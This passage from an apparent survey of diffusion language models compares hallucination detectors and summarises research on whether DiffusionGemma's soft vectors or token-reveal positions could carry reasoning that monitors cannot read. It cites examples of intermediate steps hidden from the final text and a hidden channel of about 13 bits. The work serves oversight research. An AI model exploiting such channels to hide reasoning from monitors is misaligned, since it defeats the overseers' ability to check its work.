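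Comparing rows from different studies is also risky. Contrast-consistent search, an established hidden-state method, scored between 50% and 57% on Dream's TriviaQA answers in Qian and colleagues' comparison and 89% in Zhao and colleagues', which used different labels and settings. DeMTS and DynHD report the same scores for most baselines, even though GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers for DynHD and Qwen3-8B labelled them for DeMTS. Small differences within a study may also be noise. DynHD's test sets have 300 questions each, so an AUROC of 85% has a standard error of about two points if half the answers are false.

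Qwen2.5-7B produced most of HIVE's labels and also serves as the judge, so the judge may partly be learning to reproduce its own earlier decisions. The labels agreed with human decisions on 92.5% of a sample of 120 answers, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

Transfer between datasets is the most practical test, since real users ask questions unlike those in the training data. TDGNet scored between 49% and 62% on unfamiliar datasets, close to guessing in some cases. DynHD scored 85% when moving from trivia to HotpotQA, but only 65% when moving from HotpotQA to multiple choice. TRE has no training data to overfit, and its averages of 81% to 83% are well above the 73% that DynHD and DeMTS reach on new datasets. HIVE still beat its text-only judge by 2.9 and 5.1 points on the two datasets it had not trained on. TRE is a sensible starting point for traffic that a developer can't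 predict, with a text judge added if there is enough compute to run it.

The better text detectors get much of their evidence late in the run, when the answer is nearly complete, whereas image detectors can often stop an unsafe picture much earlier. Liu and colleagues' translation experiment is consistent with this difference: probes on LLaDA barely detected major errors when 90% of tokens were masked.

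Researchers could test whether a detector picks up anything besides uncertainty by measuring its AUROC only on answers where entropy was low throughout the run. If it fell to 50%, the detector would be useless for false claims that a model makes confidently, which are the ones users are most likely to believe.

### DiffusionGemma's soft vectors

Intermediate predictions are harder to interpret in Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, because it starts from random tokens instead of masks and passes vectors as well as tokens from one denoising step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines whether these vectors let the model reason in ways that nobody can read.

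The model adapts Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model. At each step it computes a probability for every word at every position in a block of text. It then averages the words' embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input, using these probabilities as weights:

soft vector = Σ p(word) · embedding(word)

If "cat" has probability 0.7 and "dog" has 0.3, the model adds 0.7 times the vector for "cat" to 0.3 times the vector for "dog", applies a small learned transformation, and passes the result to the next step. The visible token might be only "cat". These soft vectors preserve the model's guesses even at positions where the sampler puts back a random token.

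Engels and colleagues measure the risk by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a state people can read. An autoregressive model writes a token after each forward pass, so any long chain of reasoning must go through text. If the soft vectors are unreadable, DiffusionGemma can denoise a whole block without passing through a readable state.

For 256,000-token inputs, the longest, the estimated upper bound is 21,235 for Gemma 4 and 608,016 for DiffusionGemma with 48 denoising steps, which is 28.6 times as high. If the states between steps count as readable, DiffusionGemma's figure drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the 608,016 estimate to about a third.

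### Are the states between steps readable?

To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues restricted the soft vectors. At each position they kept either the eight most likely tokens or every token with a probability above 3%, and made all other tokens equally likely. At most 33 tokens can exceed 3%, and usually far fewer do. Neither restriction changed performance on coding, mathematics and science tests, so the model needs little information beyond a short list of candidate tokens, at least on these tests.

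A short list of words could still form a code, so Engels and colleagues checked candidates against the finished text in replies to 800 real user prompts. They counted a candidate as understandable if it matched or closely resembled a final word within ten positions of its own. Among candidates above the 3% cut-off, more than 85% were understandable even in the first steps. Keeping the top eight candidates instead left many unexplained late in the run, because once one word has nearly all the probability, the other seven are largely arbitrary.

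The matching rule is generous, since each candidate can match the word at any of up to 21 positions or any of that word's 50 nearest neighbours, for about 1,070 possible matches. That is still a small part of the vocabulary, so the result suggests that most candidates are guesses about the reply. It doesn't rule out that the remaining tokens, or an unusual choice among ordinary ones, carry other information.

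Engels and colleagues also tested monitorability, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can tell what influenced a reply by reading its written reasoning and answer. In some tests, they changed the prompt in ways that altered the tested model's behaviour, and the monitor had to detect the influence. In others, every correct solution required one of a few known methods, and the monitor looked for evidence of one. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder.

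This comparison provides little evidence about reasoning within a block, because the replies filled several blocks and DiffusionGemma writes blocks in order, so much of the reasoning had to pass through finished text. The comparison also excluded tests where either model barely responded to the changed prompt, as well as the one available test of deliberate misbehaviour, where DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

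### How the text forms

The case studies trace how the model reaches individual replies. One prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. At the fourth step, the model's top guess was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count. Later text in the reply thus determined a word near the beginning, which can't happen in an autoregressive model.

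The same freedom affects how DiffusionGemma writes code. When writing a function that searches a list, it settled the main loop before the variables and comments above it. A finished program can therefore mislead readers about the order in which the model worked out the solution.

The model sometimes predicts a word before the word's position is fixed. When it wrote a function for checking brackets, it first spread the probability of "bracket" over several neighbouring positions, then concentrated it on the final ones. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. In the square-number example, whole sequences overlapped in a similar way. The model first assigned probability to both one-digit and two-digit answers, and the longer answer would have moved every later word by one position. A monitor that reads only the top prediction at each position could mistake such an overlap for nonsense.

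In the most important example for safety, the prompt asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor reading only the final reply would miss a step that the calculation depended on, but the denoising record still contains that step.

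Other runs failed because an early guess became too fixed to change. Engels and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't know how often such behaviour occurs. They caution that the model's readability may come from its particular training, and that calling the intermediate states readable could hide deceptive reasoning. They also didn't test a monitor in real use. Checking every step would give such a monitor far more material to read and raise its cost.

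### Does DiffusionGemma reason in its vectors?

Follow-up experiments were meant to find tasks where the soft vectors do more than store guesses. They first showed that the sampler caused most of the damage from keeping very few candidates. With so few, the model often got stuck repeating one token. With 96 steps instead of 48, more random sampling and a stricter rule for keeping tokens, it performed well even when each vector contained only the most likely token.

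A letter puzzle showed that the model can still calculate with less likely candidates. The prompt asked for any letter followed by the one three places later in the alphabet, and the model normally chose G and J. When the researchers raised the probability of H but kept G as the top guess, the answer moved from J towards K at the next step. Raising the probability of several letters at once made all the matching answers more likely more often than chance would predict. Similar tests with multiplication found no clear effect.

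In another test, the model used a less likely candidate that nobody had added. Asked for a sentence that reads the same backwards word by word, it began with a phrase about falling leaves. Meanwhile, "All for one and one for all" gained probability as a less likely candidate and eventually replaced that phrase. Removing the second phrase's probability partway through prevented the switch. So the vectors can affect the answer in ways that the top words don't reveal. In both cases, however, the vectors contained mixtures of readable alternatives, and there was no sign in the experiments of complex reasoning in an unreadable form.

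Probes and steering directions from Gemma 4 also worked largely unchanged in DiffusionGemma. This is encouraging for other models converted from autoregressive ones, such as Dream, but it doesn't show that directions would transfer to LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues trained from scratch.

### What carries over to masked models

In LLaDA and Dream, only the partly filled reply passes from one denoising step to the next. If people can read that text, the opaque serial depth is limited to one step, and nobody needs to show that soft vectors are readable. In this respect, the reassuring estimate of 1.1 depends on weaker assumptions for these masked models than for DiffusionGemma.

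The positions of the revealed words could still carry a little hidden information. If a sampler reveals two of 128 tokens in its first step, it chooses among 8,128 possible pairs, enough to encode about 13 bits. The model influences that choice through its confidence. LLaDA's training on randomly masked text did not reward using such a code, but reinforcement learning with a real sampler might.

Token smearing can occur in masked models too. In the forged-signature example, the denoiser predicted "with" at two neighbouring positions. But LLaDA discards these probabilities after each step and computes new ones from the visible text, so a less likely candidate can't gain strength from step to step as the phrase in DiffusionGemma did. A monitor that stores the probabilities has a record of the alternatives that LLaDA discards.

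Self-correction carries over from image diffusion only while a word is masked. While the answer to the square-number question is masked, LLaDA's top guess can change from 9 to 8 as the reasoning appears. Once the standard sampler reveals 9, the answer can't change, so LLaDA also couldn't write a 3, calculate with it and then replace it. A sampler that masks words again would allow such replacements, and its users should save every version of the text.

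The monitorability result is harder to transfer because it depends on how Gemma 4 learned to write out its reasoning and on DiffusionGemma finishing one block before starting the next. A masked model that fills a long reply as a single block could do more of its reasoning out of order. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of model on problems that fit in one block, using one monitor that reads only the final text and another that also receives the intermediate predictions.

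Storing those predictions doesn't take much space. For 128 positions, 64 steps and a vocabulary of 50,000, the full record contains about 410 million probabilities. Keeping only those above 3% leaves at most 270,000, and usually far fewer. The 3% limit worked for DiffusionGemma's performance, but a safety monitor may need a lower one, because a dangerous word with a probability of 2% would be missing from the record even if the sampler later chose it.

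These advantages disappear if developers let masked models pass on more than tokens. Zhong and colleagues' modified LLaDA receives the previous step's final hidden states, so unreadable computation can continue from one step to the next. Unlike DiffusionGemma's soft vectors, which are averages of word embeddings, these hidden states can point in any direction. Before relying on the modified LLaDA's intermediate text for monitoring, a developer would need to repeat Engels and colleagues' test on it by replacing each hidden state with a short list of words and checking whether the model still solves the problems.
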